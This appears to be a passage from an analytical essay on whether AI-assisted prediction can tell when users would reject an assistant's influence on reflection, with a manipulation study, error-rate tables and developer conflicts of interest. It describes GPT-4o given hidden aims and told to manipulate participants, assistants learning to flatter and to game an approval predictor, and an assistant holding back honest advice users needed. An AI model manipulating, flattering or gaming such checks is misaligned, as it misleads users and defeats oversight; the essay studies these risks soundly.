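Shen and colleagues tested predictions about manipulation more directly. They asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful, and told it to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

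The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which is better than chance, but predictions for individuals were still far off. The best model's typical error, with large mistakes given extra weight, was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. All four models are well behind today's best, which may predict more accurately.

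Information about the participants' personality and background barely improved the predictions, and made GPT-4o's slightly less accurate. The researchers also tried nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly. This fits DeepMind's finding that manipulative cues don't consistently predict effects on belief.

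GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate for personalised conversations with a harmful aim, with a correlation of 0.54. All four models did worst on personalised conversations with a helpful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that open tactics make changes in belief easier to predict. If so, a predictor will be least reliable for subtle influence, which is the kind users are least likely to notice and report.

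Even perfect predictions of belief change wouldn't reveal what people would accept, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

### No reflective answers to check against

Researchers can measure a predictor's accuracy only if they have the right answers. None of these studies had people's reflective verdicts on an influence.

| Predictor | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
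| Enlightened preferences | How people actually voted or answered, since nobody can observe their fully informed choice |
| Surrogates | Patients' answers about imagined illnesses |
| Digital twins | People's ordinary survey answers and choices |
| Models predicting belief change | Beliefs straight after the conversation, before the debriefing |

Earp and colleagues explain why predictions of what a patient would want are so hard to check. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and she may die before she can. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before it. Earp and colleagues recommend comparing predictors on imagined cases and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. This can show which predictor is better, but not how often it is right about patients who can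 no longer decide.

An evaluator of AI systems has an easier task because users like Dana are awake and can be questioned. The evaluator could debrief a few thousand users, record their verdicts, and train a model to predict what other users would say after the same debriefing. This would be much closer to the reflection test than predicting ordinary survey answers. Choosing at random whom to debrief would also avoid the assumption that well-informed people differ from others only in what they know.

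But the model would also learn the debriefing's flaws. If false beliefs survive the debriefing, or if people keep quiet out of politeness, an accurate model will predict the resulting verdicts. It is also unclear how to score predictions about people whose answers depend on the order of the facts. A model that gave Dana a two-thirds chance of endorsing her assistant's influence would be exactly right across the six orders, but any single answer from her would make it look too cautious or too confident.

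### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that people would reject 50 out of every 1,000 influences on reflection, and that a predictor is right 90% of the time about both the ones they would reject and the ones they would accept. This would be far better than most of the results above. It would still produce more false alarms than correct ones:

| | People would reject it | People would accept it |
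|---|---|---|
| Predictor flags it | 45 | 95 |
| Predictor passes it | 5 | 855 |

Of the 140 flags, 45 are correct, or 32%. The other 95 are false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many of them when so many influences are acceptable. If the predictor were right only 70% of the time, roughly as often as the medical prototype, it would flag 35 influences correctly and 285 wrongly, so just 11% of its flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a predictor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

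An evaluator can still use the flags to decide whom to ask. She could find up to 45 of the 50 objectionable influences by debriefing only the 140 people whose conversations the predictor flagged. She should also ask some of the other 860 to check what the predictor misses, but she would need a large sample because only about one in 172 of them would object. On a service with a million conversations a day, the predictor would flag 140,000, so she could ask only a small share of the people flagged.

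If she only wants to know how common objectionable influence is, she can correct for the predictor's errors. The predictor flags 14% of conversations, and she knows it flags 10% of acceptable influences and 90% of objectionable ones. The true rate is therefore (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%. However, a small mistake about the error rates can change the result a lot. If she thought the predictor flagged 12% of acceptable influences instead of 10%, she would calculate a true rate of 2.6%, about half the right figure. To estimate the error rates, she again needs reflective verdicts from real people.

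### When developers predict their own users' approval

An AI company has the conversations, computing power and models to make these predictions, so it may well be the one that makes them. It also has an interest in predicting that its users would approve.

People who have made medical decisions for relatives see a similar danger. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 of them, and 21 supported the idea of using a predictor. But one of their main concerns was that someone might use it to deny patients expensive care.

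A developer could truthfully report better results even though its predictor misses more objectionable influences. Suppose the developer adjusts the predictor in the table to flag fewer influences, so that it flags only 60% of objectionable ones and 2% of acceptable ones. It then flags 30 influences correctly and 19 wrongly. The share of correct flags rises from 32% to 61%, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, but the predictor misses 20 objectionable influences instead of 5.

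The predictor may also share the assistant's mistakes. If a company trains both systems on the same user ratings, the assistant may learn to flatter people, a risk Smith and colleagues also mention, and the predictor may learn that people welcome flattery. The problem gets worse if the company then trains the assistant to win the predictor's approval, because this rewards any influence the predictor wrongly approves.

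The study by Shen and colleagues gives a slight hint that a model may underestimate its own influence. GPT-4o was both the persuader and one of the predictors. Its predictions of how far people's beliefs would move were 1.3 points too low on average, while two of the other three models predicted too much movement. But GPT-4o also made the most accurate predictions overall, and the main experiment used no other persuader, so it may have underestimated people's openness to persuasion in general rather than its own influence.

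An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict by setting the threshold for a flag in advance and debriefing a random sample of users herself to check the predictions. The company could also use predictions only to add restrictions. The assistant would hold back or ask first when the prediction is that a user would reject an influence, but a prediction that she would approve would never excuse something the company's other rules forbid. This resembles OpenAI's rule that GPT may raise a doubt about a request but may not treat its prediction as the user's decision. With the predictor in the table, though, the assistant would still hold back or ask first over 95 acceptable influences in every 1,000, including some honest advice that people needed.
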